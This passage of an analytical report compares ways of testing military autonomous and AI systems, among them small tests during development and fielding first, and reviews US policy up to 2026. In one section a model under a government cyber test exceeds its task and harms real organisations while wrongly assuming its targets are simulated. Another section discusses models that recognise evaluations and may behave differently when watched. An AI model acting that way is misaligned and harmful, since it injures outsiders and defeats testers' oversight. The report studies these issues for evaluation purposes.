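Results from testing the complete system can be too noisy to interpret. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Kaliyev and Maryanskyy of ten recent designs for coordinating agents. In seven of them, the reported effect was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

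Long tasks can also magnify small faults. Suppose a mission has 50 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and any failure ruins the mission. If the steps are independent, the mission succeeds with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If each step succeeds only 98% of the time, that probability falls to 36%. A test of a few hundred steps could easily miss that one-point difference. Real agents can sometimes recover from a mistake, so the calculation exaggerates the fall, but it shows why a good score on single steps may be poor evidence about a whole mission.

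### Users' habits alter performance

An operational test measures a team of people and machines, and the people change as they get used to the machine. Suppose the scout drone misses 10% of vehicles and a soldier who reviews the footage catches half of the ones it missed, so the team misses 5%. After several quiet months, the soldier reviews only one search in five and so catches a tenth of the drone's misses. The team now misses 9%, although the drone has not changed.

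Research on automation supports this pattern. Richard and colleagues cite studies showing that operators pay less attention as a system becomes more reliable in routine use, and are then less ready to step in when it fails. Explanations from the system don't always help, and can make users rely on it too much, particularly if they only make its answers seem more plausible.

A test with soldiers who started using the drone last week will miss habits that take months to develop. How often users accept the system's recommendations is also an ambiguous measure of trust, since acceptance can rise either because the recommendations are good or because users have come to approve them automatically.

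The National Academies committee found that the Air Force had no standard way to develop and assess measures of how well people and AI systems work together. It wanted testers to assess user trust from design through to service. Figueiredo and colleagues similarly argued that, in British programmes, operators' trust develops during design, training and deployment, which blurs the line between technical and operational assurance.

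Richard and colleagues don't assess how to test supervision, because doing so requires experiments on human subjects, which were outside the practices they reviewed. Their criticism of this assumption is well supported by older research on automation, but they don't establish how badly agentic systems violate it.

### A realistic test can be dangerous

The standard theory calls for realism, and realism carries risks when nobody can say confidently what a machine will do. Figueiredo and colleagues worked through the case of an autonomous aircraft that has to fly alongside crewed fast jets. They proposed to build up to it gradually:

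1. Testers simulate all the aircraft.
2. Real jets fly, and their data go to the autonomous aircraft's software on the ground.
3. The autonomous aircraft flies over a test range while the pilots sit in simulators. It receives their simulated positions as though the jets were nearby.
4. The autonomous aircraft and the jets all fly, but in separate areas.
5. Testers reduce the separation as their confidence grows.

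The sequence protects the pilots, but it leaves the most important condition, a real close encounter between a jet and an unpredictable aircraft, until last.

Software can harm outsiders as well. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI developer Anthropic. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off, and AISI had given the model internet access because a real attacker would have it. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

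AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, after restricting internet access and introducing live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The restrictions make another incident less likely, but they also remove some of the realism that internet access was meant to provide.

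*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated reruns, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. The researchers did not accept this as an excuse. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

### Models that recognise a test

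Testers have rarely had to defend the assumption that equipment, such as an artillery shell, behaves the same way whether or not anyone is evaluating it. Recent language models give them reason to defend it. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, a model considered whether it was being evaluated. The test was part of the research behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

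A model's ability to recognise a test could distort the results in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for this ability, describes how a model might behave well because it is being observed, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Testers who don't know which effect is larger can't simply correct the score.

Evidence that a model recognises a test does not prove that it behaves differently, however. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, treats recognition and behaviour change as separate questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that stating that they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. The same paper also mentions an outside evaluator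 that declined to give an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

Anthropic has looked inside its models for an effect of test awareness. For Claude Mythos 5.2, its reviewers linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post that quotes these figures, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic said little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse. Without that information, a buyer knows that the test may be biased but not by how much.

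All this evidence concerns general-purpose language models, mostly in text-based or simulated tasks. A small model that labels each picture from the scout drone separately has no obvious way to behave differently because it is being tested, but a command system built on a language model might have one. If so, a field exercise with real units and equipment could be harder for the system to distinguish from actual use, which would favour operational testing.

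### Air, ground, sea and command software

These difficulties probably don't matter equally for every kind of system. Direct comparisons are scarce, but how each kind operates suggests which difficulty matters most for it.

For large autonomous aircraft, the main difficulty is probably the danger of live tests. An aircraft that misbehaves can hit another aircraft or crash outside the test area, and it can't stop where it is. Flight suits the standard theory comparatively well, since testers can describe much of an aircraft's performance in terms of altitude, speed and weather. The scout drone is a partial exception, because it is small enough to test fairly safely and its hardest task is to interpret what it sees on the ground.

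For ground vehicles, interpolation is likely to be the bigger problem. A vehicle may meet mud, rubble, long grass, smoke and frightened animals in countless combinations, and testers have no short list of variables that captures them. Figueiredo and colleagues noted that even a simple vision-based system for avoiding obstacles can generate an almost infinite set of possibilities. A ground vehicle can at least brake when it is uncertain, so testers can run many live trials in a fenced area.

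A ship's voyage may last for weeks, and everything that happens on it shares the same hull, similar weather and whatever the system has stored since leaving port. Suppose an uncrewed ship meets 200 other vessels on one voyage, and the correlation between its results is 0.2. By the formula for grouped trials, those encounters provide as much information as 200 / (1 + 199 × 0.2), or about five, independent ones. Underwater vessels are also harder to supervise, because radio barely penetrates seawater and an operator may not learn of a mistake until much later.

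Command software is the easiest of the four to run repeatedly. If testers disconnect it from real weapons and networks, they can try thousands of scenarios without endangering anyone. Their main problem is scoring its answers. A thousand campaign plans provide little evidence if experts can't agree which ones are good, and the effect of a plan also depends on what the commander and the enemy do next. Memory is nearly as big a problem, because a useful assistant has to keep track of a campaign as it develops.

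### People and ordinary software are unpredictable too

Defenders of the standard theory can reply that armed forces have always relied on unpredictable things, and that nobody concludes soldiers or conventional software are untestable. Soldiers learn during a test, interpret their orders and behave better when an evaluator is watching. A single wrong character can crash a conventional program.

The reply works well against sweeping claims about AI. For testing purposes, the Department of Defense treats AI that follows rules written by programmers as "just software" and expects standard methods to work. The National Academies committee said in 2023 that most AI models did not learn in the field and that most were deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same output. It attributed much of the apparent randomness to noisy sensors and changing surroundings. It also thought that the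 basic principles of systems engineering applied to AI as they did to aircraft. The objection that the test article keeps changing therefore does not apply to a scout drone with a frozen model until that model is updated.

The comparison with ordinary software is weaker when a learned model fails. Programmers can usually trace a conventional fault to particular lines of code, correct them and work out which other functions use those lines. If the drone mistakes haystacks for lorries, engineers have no such lines to correct. They can retrain the model, but then they have to check whether retraining has changed anything else.

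Examiners also know a great deal about how people fail. They expect a tired lookout to do worse at night, and can reasonably assume that a driver who copes with rain and with darkness will usually manage both together. AI models often fail in less intuitive ways, as the National Academies committee observed, so the same examiners may not know which conditions to test.

People's mistakes are also more varied. Suppose ten soldiers each have a 10% chance of missing a netted vehicle. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If ten drones each have the same 10% chance but share a model and much the same view, the chance that all ten miss it might be close to 10%. Soldiers share training and habits, so their errors aren't fully independent either, but they are less alike than the drones' errors.

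The comparison with people also makes one large test harder to defend. Armed forces start a pilot on simple flights under supervision, add harder tasks as the pilot gains experience, and keep checking afterwards, rather than examining the pilot once and assuming the result will hold for an entire career.

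## The case for many small tests throughout development

Supporters of small, frequent tests want to treat an autonomous system much as an air force treats a new pilot. Soldiers would try early versions in the field, developers would fix what went wrong, and testing would continue for as long as the system kept changing. Most would still hold a larger test before full production but would expect few surprises from it.

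### From final examination to continuous testing

The idea predates the current interest in AI. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) argued that the Pentagon was using operational testing badly. The final test came too late for engineers to fix problems cheaply. It was officially pass-or-fail, but officials almost never cancelled a weapon because of it (the Sergeant York was a rare exception). For expensive systems, testers often couldn't afford enough trials to reach a confident verdict.

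The panel wanted operational testing to supply information throughout development. It proposed small tests with typical users, a simulated enemy and less scripting than usual. Where that was impractical, developmental testers could at least add some operational features to their own trials. DOT&E would remain an independent evaluator.

The panel illustrated the difference by inventing a ship-launched missile, the QZ5, and telling its story twice. Each of the missile's problems had occurred in a real system. The QZ5 uses technology from an older land-based missile, the QZ4, which had been unreliable in cold, wet conditions. It hits its target well over 80% of the time in ordinary conditions, but only 30% of the time when the enemy uses very heavy smoke or a similar screen.

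In the first version of the scenario, nobody has archived the QZ4 results, so the test designer doesn't think to try cold and wet weather together. Missiles are expensive, so the final test is small and has only a 60% chance of revealing the reliability problems. The test misses them, so the QZ5 goes into full production and later spends 12 months out of service for repairs. The testers also use only modest amounts of smoke, so when a potential enemy develops a heavier smoke screen, officials wrongly guess that the missile will still work.

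In the second version, testers look up the QZ4 results and run small trials in cold, wet weather during development. Engineers fix the faults early. The final test is shorter because the testers can draw on the QZ4 data. They also have time to test the missile in heavy smoke, so commanders learn when not to rely on it.

The story illustrates the reasoning, but its missile is invented, so it can't show how much money a real programme would save. Much of the benefit in the story also came from the archive, since a tester who had read the QZ4 results could have included cold, wet weather in a single large test.

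By 2006 the Pentagon preferred "evolutionary acquisition", in which a programme develops a weapon in planned stages, adding capabilities at each. The National Research Council's *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006) argued that this approach made continuous testing even more important, since each fielded version could provide data for the next. It considered full operational tests practical only at stages with major upgrades or important new capabilities. At other stages, testers would rely on smaller tests of components and functions, made as realistic as necessary. The report still regarded operational testing as the only way to verify that a system was effective and suitable.

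The committee also had some evidence that engineers' tests were missing faults that users would encounter. Systems typically ran two to four times longer before their first failure in developmental tests than in operational ones. In 2000 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had reported that 80% of recent Army systems reaching operational test fell short of even half their required reliability. The committee therefore wanted testers to push systems hard at the start, or "break it big early", in a phrase from a GAO presentation on industrial practice.

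The committee also suggested testing a system in the most stressful conditions it could handle, then inferring how it would perform in easier ones. This advice suits AI less well because the inference depends on performance changing smoothly between conditions, which testers can't assume for the scout drone's recognition model.

The report from the 2021 ARLIS workshop in Maryland called for a move from a "test mindset", which checks a machine against functional requirements, to a "readiness mindset", which assesses the people and the machine as one system in the setting where they will work. Testers should ask whether a tool solves the right problem, whether using it adds mental effort, and whether operators rely on it appropriately. For example, they would look for soldiers who ignore a good drone or trust a bad one.

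Two years later, senior test officials at the Pentagon and Naval Air Systems Command set out a broader plan in *Test and Evaluation as a Continuum* (2023). They complained that contractors' tests, developmental tests and operational tests were still run in series, so problems in realistic missions emerged just before fielding. By then programmes had neither the time nor the money to fix them, and often cut functions or accepted worse performance instead. The officials wanted evaluation to begin when planners first define the mission and continue through service, with one framework showing what information each decision needs and which test will provide it.

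They also emphasised computer models, and called a shared modelling environment the most critical requirement for their plan. Live tests would still be needed, partly to check the models. The 2023 plan differs from the small field trials that the 1998 panel had in mind, because a programme could follow it closely and still send soldiers into the field only rarely.

### How such a programme runs

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives a more detailed procedure. It is advice, so programmes don't have to follow it. The guidebook recommends starting small because an autonomous system can interact with its surroundings in far too many ways to test them all. For the scout drone, the procedure might go like this:

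1. Engineers run thousands of simulated trials of one component, such as the recognition model.
2. They set aside conditions in which the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, since further trials there would teach them little.
3. Testers use the remaining conditions for a few realistic trials, which are slower and more expensive.
4. If the realistic trials contradict the simulation, engineers correct the simulation and repeat the affected runs.
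5. They add another component, such as the route planner, or a wider range of conditions, and begin again. Eventually soldiers are testing the whole drone in realistic operations.

The second step saves a lot of work but carries two risks. A learned model can fail in scattered, unexpected places, so testers should still try a few conditions that look easy. The realistic trials also concentrate on difficult or uncertain cases, so their raw success rate does not estimate the drone's success rate in service. A drone that finds vehicles in 60% of deliberately difficult searches might do much better over a normal month.

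Users join the testing before the design is fixed. At that stage they might fly a borrowed commercial drone and discover that nobody can read its screen in bright sunlight, or that its reports use a different map format from their radios. Users can find both problems without a working recognition model, and both are easier to solve before the developer has chosen the screen and written the reporting software.

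Each later version gets a short field trial. The platoon tries a few tasks, such as finding vehicles, recovering the drone after it loses its radio link, and replacing a damaged rotor. It repeats them in more than one environment, because success on open farmland may be weak evidence of success in a town.

Good records make these trials much more useful. The 1998 panel wanted a common archive of developmental tests, operational tests and performance in service, including the reasons for test decisions. For an autonomous system, the record should also include the machine's choices. If the drone misses a lorry, its log should record whether it flew over the lorry, whether the model detected anything there and with what confidence, and whether a soldier dismissed the alert. Testers can then tell whether the route planner, the model or the human team failed, and each failure needs a different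 repair.

After each change, developers repeat earlier tests. They can replay all the saved footage through the new recognition model overnight, which costs far less than flying again. But the replay can't test the new route planner, which might have sent the drone somewhere else and produced different footage. So the platoon also has to repeat a few earlier searches in the field.

Developers will want to train the model on footage of its failures. If they use all of it, good results on that footage may show only that the model has learned to recognise particular lorries in particular fields. According to the Department of Defense's manual on testing AI, the data that testers withhold from developers is expected to grow over time. In a programme of small tests, testers could add some footage from every trial to this withheld data.

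### A year with the scout drone

In the following invented schedule, soldiers fly 120 scored searches over a year. Half are in small trials and half are in a final test:

| Month | Version | Scored searches | New conditions | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Borrowed commercial drone | None | Soldiers practise the task and agree on scoring with testers and developers | None |
| 3 | 1 | 12 | Farmland and forest by day, with vehicles in the open | None |
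| 5 | 2 | 12 | A town by day | 4 searches from month 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 12 | All three kinds of terrain at night | 4 daytime searches |
| 9 | 4 | 12 | Vehicles under netting, by day and night | 4 searches without netting |
| 10 | 5 | 12 | A different platoon, unfamiliar ground and an opposing team that hides the vehicles as it likes | 4 searches in conditions where earlier versions failed |
| 12 | 6, frozen | 60 | All 12 combinations of terrain, light and concealment, on ground the developers haven't seen | None |

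Suppose version 2 fails in two of its eight town searches. The logs show that it flew over the missing vans, but the model rejected them because shop awnings covered their roofs. The developers retrain the model on pictures of partly covered vans. When they replay the earlier footage, the new model finds the vans but also reports several market stalls as lorries. They retrain it again, and the platoon includes a town search among the tests it repeats in month 7.

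As the earlier calculations showed, 12 searches are too few to distinguish a good drone from a mediocre one. They are much better at exposing common faults. If a fault ruins 30% of searches, the chance that it appears at least once in 12 is 1 − 0.7¹², or about 99%. For a fault that ruins only 2% of searches, the chance is 22%. Even if that rarer fault survives through all five versions, the 60 small-trial searches have only about a 70% chance of revealing it. (These figures assume independent searches and a fault that is equally likely in every condition.)

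Every search in an early trial leaves one fewer for the final test. Suppose the platoon saved all 120 searches for the final test, and the drone's true success rate was 85%. With the pass mark of 104 from the earlier table, the drone would pass about 36% of the time.

Under the small-step schedule, the final test has 60 searches and a pass mark of 54, which makes it about as hard for an 80% drone to pass as the single large test. If the early trials lead to no improvement, the same 85% drone passes only 18% of the time. If they raise its true rate to 87.5%, its chance of passing returns to 36%, and at a true rate of 95% it passes 97% of the time.

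In this example, the early trials therefore save as much testing as they require if they improve the drone by 2.5 percentage points. The calculation doesn't count their results as evidence about version 6. If testers can justify counting some of those results, the final test could be even shorter.

The schedule also helps only if people use the results. A developer who receives the town footage in month 5 but has already committed to a camera and a training budget may not be able to do much with it. The contract needs to leave time and money for changes, and someone has to be willing to delay version 3 if version 2 does badly enough.

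### What supporters expect to gain

The most obvious expected benefit of many small tests is finding problems earlier, which should make repairs cheaper. Before production, engineers can change a missile's wiring by altering a drawing and perhaps a few prototypes, but after production they may have to open every missile.

The argument is a little different for software, because a developer can send a corrected model to a thousand drones almost as cheaply as to one. Finding a flaw early still helps if other parts of the design depend on the flawed one. For example, if the recognition model needs a better camera to find netted vehicles, it's much better to know before the factory has built a thousand drones with the old camera. Late discovery may also harm soldiers who use the faulty version in the meantime.

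The National Research Council's 2006 committee thought that combining data across stages of development could bring tremendous benefits, but acknowledged that little had been measured. It said that only trials on real defence systems could establish the gains, and recommended a pilot study of a few programmes.

Supporters also expect small tests to cover more conditions. A final test that lasts a few weeks takes place in one season, often on one range. Trials spread over a year can include snow, summer foliage and autumn mud without keeping a large test team in the field throughout.

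Testing throughout development also helps users. People who fly several versions of the drone can learn where it is reliable and where they should check its work, which specialists call "calibrated" trust. *Test and Evaluation as a Continuum* describes this trust as especially important in combat, where soldiers may have to decide almost instantly whether to rely on a machine.

But a platoon that has worked with the drone for nine months is no longer typical. Its soldiers may be so used to working around the drone's weaknesses that they stop reporting them. The schedule therefore brings in a new platoon in month 10, and the final test should use typical soldiers too. Experience with old versions can also mislead soldiers. A soldier who learned that version 3 was poor at night may keep ignoring version 6's correct alerts, or may trust version 6 in a town because version 4 did well there.

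Finally, regular tests should keep the evidence current. If a buyer relies on a final test from two years ago, the results may describe software that is no longer in use. A recent small trial gives less precise results, but they apply to the version soldiers have.

Testing each version in the field gets harder as updates become more frequent. The Department of Defense guidebook discusses weekly or even daily updates, and acknowledges that the speed and quality of testing conflict. A platoon can't fly 12 searches for every daily release, so automated tests would have to check most versions, and field trials would sample a few of them.

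The guidebook lists other difficulties. Contracts may not provide for continuous testing, which becomes harder as systems grow. It may be "optimistic" to assume that contractors' tests, government tests and operator training will fit together efficiently. Cheap stand-ins make early trials affordable, but those trials can miss interactions that occur only in the complete system.

Incentives may be the hardest problem. According to the National Research Council's 2006 committee, programmes that revealed failures early fared worse in the funding system than programmes that seemed to have no problems. Contractors and officials therefore tended to choose tests in which the weapon would do well. If nothing else changes, programmes required to run six tests a year may choose easy ones.

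The roughly 250 uncoordinated tests of the M16 support this worry. A common plan, shared records and realistic conditions would have helped more than another 50 tests. Supporters of small tests generally ask for all three, but a busy programme may find it easier to test often than to meet these requirements.

### How far the rules have followed

The Department of Defense's December 2024 manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems comes close to requiring continuous testing. It requires operational testing to keep pace with the development of the AI model and continue after the system enters service. Programme managers must set criteria for when a fielded system needs another operational test. Test plans must identify the tests to repeat after retraining. Testers must automate as much of this work as possible and support ways for a fielded system to return to an earlier version or a safer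 mode if something goes wrong.

The manual does not cover reinforcement learning or generative AI, which is a large gap. It excludes a planning assistant built on a language model, for example, although such a system may change faster than a simple image recogniser and be harder to score. The department plans to revise its testing policies by the end of 2026, which could change these rules.

Programmes that mainly buy software can use a separate acquisition route, where they are expected to deliver and test in short cycles. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined how well this route would serve an AI programme. They invented one AI programme and one conventional software programme, then traced the documents and decisions that each would need during planning.

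Lugo and Davis found a workable basis for frequent delivery and AI testing in the policy they studied. However, the core instructions included much less on when to retrain a model, how to manage declining performance, or how to trace a model back to its training data. Some of this advice was in supplementary documents, but each programme office had to work out how to apply it. Guidance on retraining matters for small tests because retraining a model creates a new version to test. Lugo and Davis used invented programmes to study the policy, so they couldn't show how often real offices struggle with these gaps.

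Traditional weapons programmes had moved less towards repeated testing. In December 2025 GAO reported that testing as a continuum was neither in Pentagon policy nor practised across the department. The rules for software and urgent purchases included some practices GAO recommends, such as repeated testing and regular feedback from users, but the rules for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending generally did not require them. In June 2025 those routes included 79 major programmes with planned investment of about $2.3 trillion, and 20 faster prototyping and fielding programmes with about $44.5 billion.

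GAO also read the acquisition strategies and test plans of eight programmes, including the F-35, the Ford-class aircraft carrier and an Army headset that displays information to soldiers. It found no evidence that the programmes had implemented its recommended practices. Some Army and Navy test plans supported repeated testing, but inconsistently. Eight programmes can't represent the whole department, but GAO picked them partly because interviews or documents suggested that they might be using modern design tools or test methods, so the sample should have been relatively favourable.

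The interviews help to explain the result. Officials from nearly half the programmes said they had not consulted testers while writing their acquisition strategies. Air Force testers depended on those strategies and the resulting contracts for access to contractors' data and models, and had sometimes waited an extra year while officials negotiated that access. Testers cannot run small tests early in development if they are still waiting for the data. Navy testers said that many programme managers put off testing while they dealt with other problems.

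In the 1990s, Secretary of Defense William Perry had already asked for earlier involvement by operational testers and more combined developmental and operational tests, as the National Research Council noted in 1998. Officials have received similar advice for three decades, which suggests that something other than ignorance has kept them from following it.

GAO made 13 recommendations, mostly for rules that would require early involvement by testers, repeated testing and continuing feedback from users. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Its replies included several objections:

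- The department and the Navy said GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays. GAO revised its report to make clear that the delays had several causes, including technical problems that programmes discovered late.
- The department asked GAO to estimate the costs and savings of its recommendations. GAO agreed that the department should weigh the costs but did not provide an estimate.
- The department accepted that repeated testing helps a programme deliver a "minimum viable product", the first version useful enough to field. But it said that acquisition strategies determine what that product is, and test plans do not. GAO replied that the department had misunderstood how leading companies develop such products.
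- Test officials said they lacked the authority to make programmes consult testers about acquisition strategies. The Pentagon's acquisition office would have to change its own policy first, which the department agreed to do.

The request for a cost estimate was reasonable. GAO based its recommendations on the practices of successful companies, but a company can test a consumer product every week without the expense of sending a warship to sea. Without an estimate, the department can't tell which programmes would benefit most.

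The Navy rejected the recommendation to require "end user agreements", which would set out how users give feedback throughout testing. It said its policy already directed programmes to work with fleet operators, operational testers and others to identify the tasks, measures and conditions for a test. GAO replied that this was not a process for continuing feedback. For the scout drone, the Navy's policy would have the platoon help plan the trials, while a user agreement would also have it say after each version what still needed fixing. GAO is right that the two differ, though it offered no evidence that a formal agreement would make developers listen to users.

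Some of the rules were already changing. The Pentagon had drafted a developmental testing policy that described testing as a "campaign of learning" over a system's whole life. The Army had drafted a policy that provided for continuous operational testing, but had no date for publishing it. In November 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered a more adaptable approach to testing and less oversight of it. GAO had finished most of its work by then and did not assess the order. More flexible rules could make small tests easier to arrange, but less oversight could make it easier for programmes to skip inconvenient tests.

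At a 2025 conference in Portsmouth, Andy Caldwell, who heads research, development, test and evaluation in a Ministry of Defence directorate, described similar obstacles in Britain. He said the lines between experiments, tests and training were blurring, but he called the organisations involved "a sea of islands", each working independently, according to ITEA (2025), an association for test professionals. The ministry was trying to make its test data easier to find and reuse, much as the 1998 panel had urged the Pentagon to do.

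## The case for fielding first and testing in use

People who would field first want engineers to check that the scout drone flies safely and does something useful, then give it to soldiers and learn the rest from real missions. They think delay is itself dangerous, and they doubt that any test range can reproduce a war. In a programme of small tests, by contrast, the platoon flies early versions over practice ground, and the drone goes to war only after a later version passes.

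### What waiting costs

Suppose the enemy changes its netting and jammers about every 12 weeks in response to the drones already flying. A drone version built for current conditions is then useful for about 12 weeks. A ten-week test leaves about two weeks to use it, and the test results apply to defenses that are about to change.

Real use also supplies conditions that testers can't arrange, such as an enemy who keeps looking for tricks that the opposing team on a test range hasn't thought of. It produces far more trials too. If 20 platoons each fly 15 searches a week, they complete 300 in total, roughly the number needed for a 95% chance of meeting a fault that appears in 1% of conditions.

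Soldiers can die while waiting for equipment that would have protected them. When Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth announced his acquisition reforms in November 2025, he called modernising the department "a matter of life and death". He then revealed that he had been repeating, almost word for word, a speech Donald Rumsfeld gave as defense secretary on 10 September 2001, according to Rev's transcript, *Hegseth at National War College*.

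A simple calculation shows when the argument holds. Let *T* be the number of weeks that a full test would take, and *q* the chance that the drone has a serious fault. A sound drone prevents *b* casualties a week. A faulty one causes *h* casualties a week until soldiers notice and stop using it, which takes *D* weeks. Fielding at once is better if

(1 − *q*) × *b* × *T* > *q* × *h* × *D*.

Suppose the test takes ten weeks, the chance of a serious fault is 30%, a sound drone prevents one casualty a week and a faulty one causes two. Waiting costs an expected 0.7 × 1 × 10, or 7 casualties. If soldiers notice a fault within two weeks, fielding at once costs only 0.3 × 2 × 2, or 1.2. If they take 12 weeks to notice, it costs 7.2, and waiting is slightly better. (The calculation generously assumes that the test would catch every serious fault.)

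The formula does not include the drone's useful life, provided that the drone stays useful for longer than the test lasts. If the enemy changes quickly, ten lost weeks are a larger share of what the drone could ever achieve, but the decision depends on how much harm a bad version does and how soon somebody withdraws it.

*Unleashing the Warfighting Acquisition System*, a commentary by people who helped shape the Pentagon's reforms, makes a related case, favouring an "85% solution" now over a perfect one years later. That is sensible if the missing 15% is range or battery life, which soldiers can plan around, but less so if nobody knows what is missing.

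### Ukraine's front line

The war in Ukraine is the clearest example of learning in use. Ukrainian and Russian forces change radio frequencies, jammers and guidance so often that a drone that works well one month may be much less useful a few months later. When jamming cut the radio links of small attack drones, both sides began steering some of them through long, thin fibre-optic cables, which jammers can't affect. A test designed around jamming would have done little to expose the new drones' main weakness, which is that the cable can snag or break.

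In July 2025 Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence technology agency, invited foreign manufacturers to test their equipment at the front under a scheme called Test in Ukraine. A company sends its equipment and trains the users online, then Ukrainian forces try it and report back. Interceptor drones and AI-guided systems were among Brave1's priorities. These trials resemble the tactical tests described earlier, except that the opponent is real and the soldiers may depend on how the equipment performs.

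Ukraine also gives units points for strikes they can confirm with video. Units can spend the points on more drones and other equipment through Brave1's online market, so manufacturers learn quickly what soldiers want. The points are an incomplete measure of reliability because they count successes but not the drones that crashed, lost contact or hit the wrong thing.

Ukraine's circumstances make fielding first unusually attractive. Many of its drones are cheap enough to lose, and soldiers who wait for a better-tested model may have to fight without one. They also face a capable enemy every day, which provides evidence of how well the drones work. A country at peace can hand out equipment just as quickly, but it doesn't get the same evidence. For example, a Pentagon memorandum reported by DefenseScoop called for cheap, expendable drones in every US squad by the end of 2026 and for mock drone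 battles in training. Squads could learn a great deal from those battles, but their opponents would be other Americans.

### The November 2025 acquisition reforms

Since November 2025, the White House and the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, have issued three sets of policies that favor faster fielding. None of them can repeal a statute, so the law on final tests for major weapons still applies.

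Hegseth's memorandum of 7 November 2025 reorganised weapons buying around senior officials called portfolio acquisition executives, each responsible for a group of related programmes and required to prioritise speed. According to *From DAS to WAS* (2025), a summary by the law firm Covington, these officials set up councils that can trade one requirement against another and waive technical standards that no statute requires. The department had 150 days to rewrite its main acquisition instructions and had to cut required documents to the legal minimum.

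Hastings (2026), in *Discussion on Hegseth memo*, gives more detail on testing. Programmes should, where practicable, set a date for first fielding, a goal for unit cost and a minimum standard of effectiveness. Everything else remains negotiable during development. The main measure of an executive's portfolio is the time from an approved need to a working capability, while the share of equipment ready for missions is a secondary measure. (Hastings's slides give the memorandum a slightly different title from the final one, so some of the wording may differ too.)

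The memorandum calls for permanent test facilities and approved procedures through which developers can keep updating fielded systems. It also calls for continuous contact between users and developers, with a formal review at least once a year. Where safety permits, a programme may replace a component without requalifying the whole system. This would save a lot of repeated work on a radio that has a well-defined interface with the rest of the system, but it is riskier for learned components, which can pass alone and still fail together.

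The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, which accompanied the memorandum, sets out the reduction in oversight. It returns oversight of testing to the military services for most programmes and concentrates central oversight on the most critical ones. It promises fewer "bureaucratic test managers", more people who run tests, better ranges, and more simulation and automated testing. It also calls for more certification by outside parties and by established vendors themselves. The strategy came six months after Hegseth cut DOT&E's staff.

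Fewer managers and more testers could produce more evidence and faster decisions. But the services would then both buy most systems and oversee their testing.

### The January 2026 AI strategy

In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with data sharing, contracting and hiring. Secretary Hegseth ordered the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

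The board cannot waive the legal requirement for a final operational test of a major weapon. But much of the department's guidance on testing AI is policy, not law, so the board appears able to waive it. That could include the rules requiring testers to withhold some data from developers and to keep testing after a system enters service.

In the strategy, Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries from vendors in a way that "enables" the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release. He made this a primary criterion for buying models, so a vendor must be able to supply a new model quickly. The strategy is often described as requiring the department to adopt new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, within that time, but it does not order every unit to use every new model. Officials whose speed is measured every month may still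 feel pressure to act as if it did.

Hegseth argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its operators intend.) He wanted to measure success by putting AI in operators' hands, gathering feedback within days and updating the software faster than an enemy could adapt. Another memorandum issued the same day, the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), described the strategy as embracing "continuous test and evaluation".

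The strategy applies the same approach to very different uses. One project gives three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models. Another, Agent Network, develops agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Someone drafting a routine letter can usually spot a bad sentence before sending it, but a commander may not discover a bad target until after the strike. Both *h* and *D* are much larger for battle management, so evidence that justifies fielding a writing assistant doesn't justify fielding a targeting system.

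### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". It also requires testing to ensure that AI systems are reliable, secure and able to work together. Several of its orders bear on tests:

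- Within 90 days, the Secretary had to update the department's directive on autonomy in weapons. Annual reviews are to follow.
- Within 120 days, agencies had to revise their purchasing procedures so that they could bring in advanced models from several vendors rapidly.
- Also within 120 days, the Secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing AI. Two senior White House officials review the methods before any publication.
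- A plan for more computing power should include an AI test range for national security, if money is available.

The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no vendor can materially modify a model they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help testers considerably, because if a vendor could silently replace the model behind a command system, testers could not tell which version had produced last month's results.

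NSPM-11 contains no 30-day deployment rule. That figure comes from the January strategy.

### How fielding first differs from frequent testing

Phrases such as "continuous testing" and "rapid feedback" can describe either approach, because in both, soldiers use early versions and developers improve them. The approaches differ in what people can measure, whose safety is at stake and what happens after a bad result.

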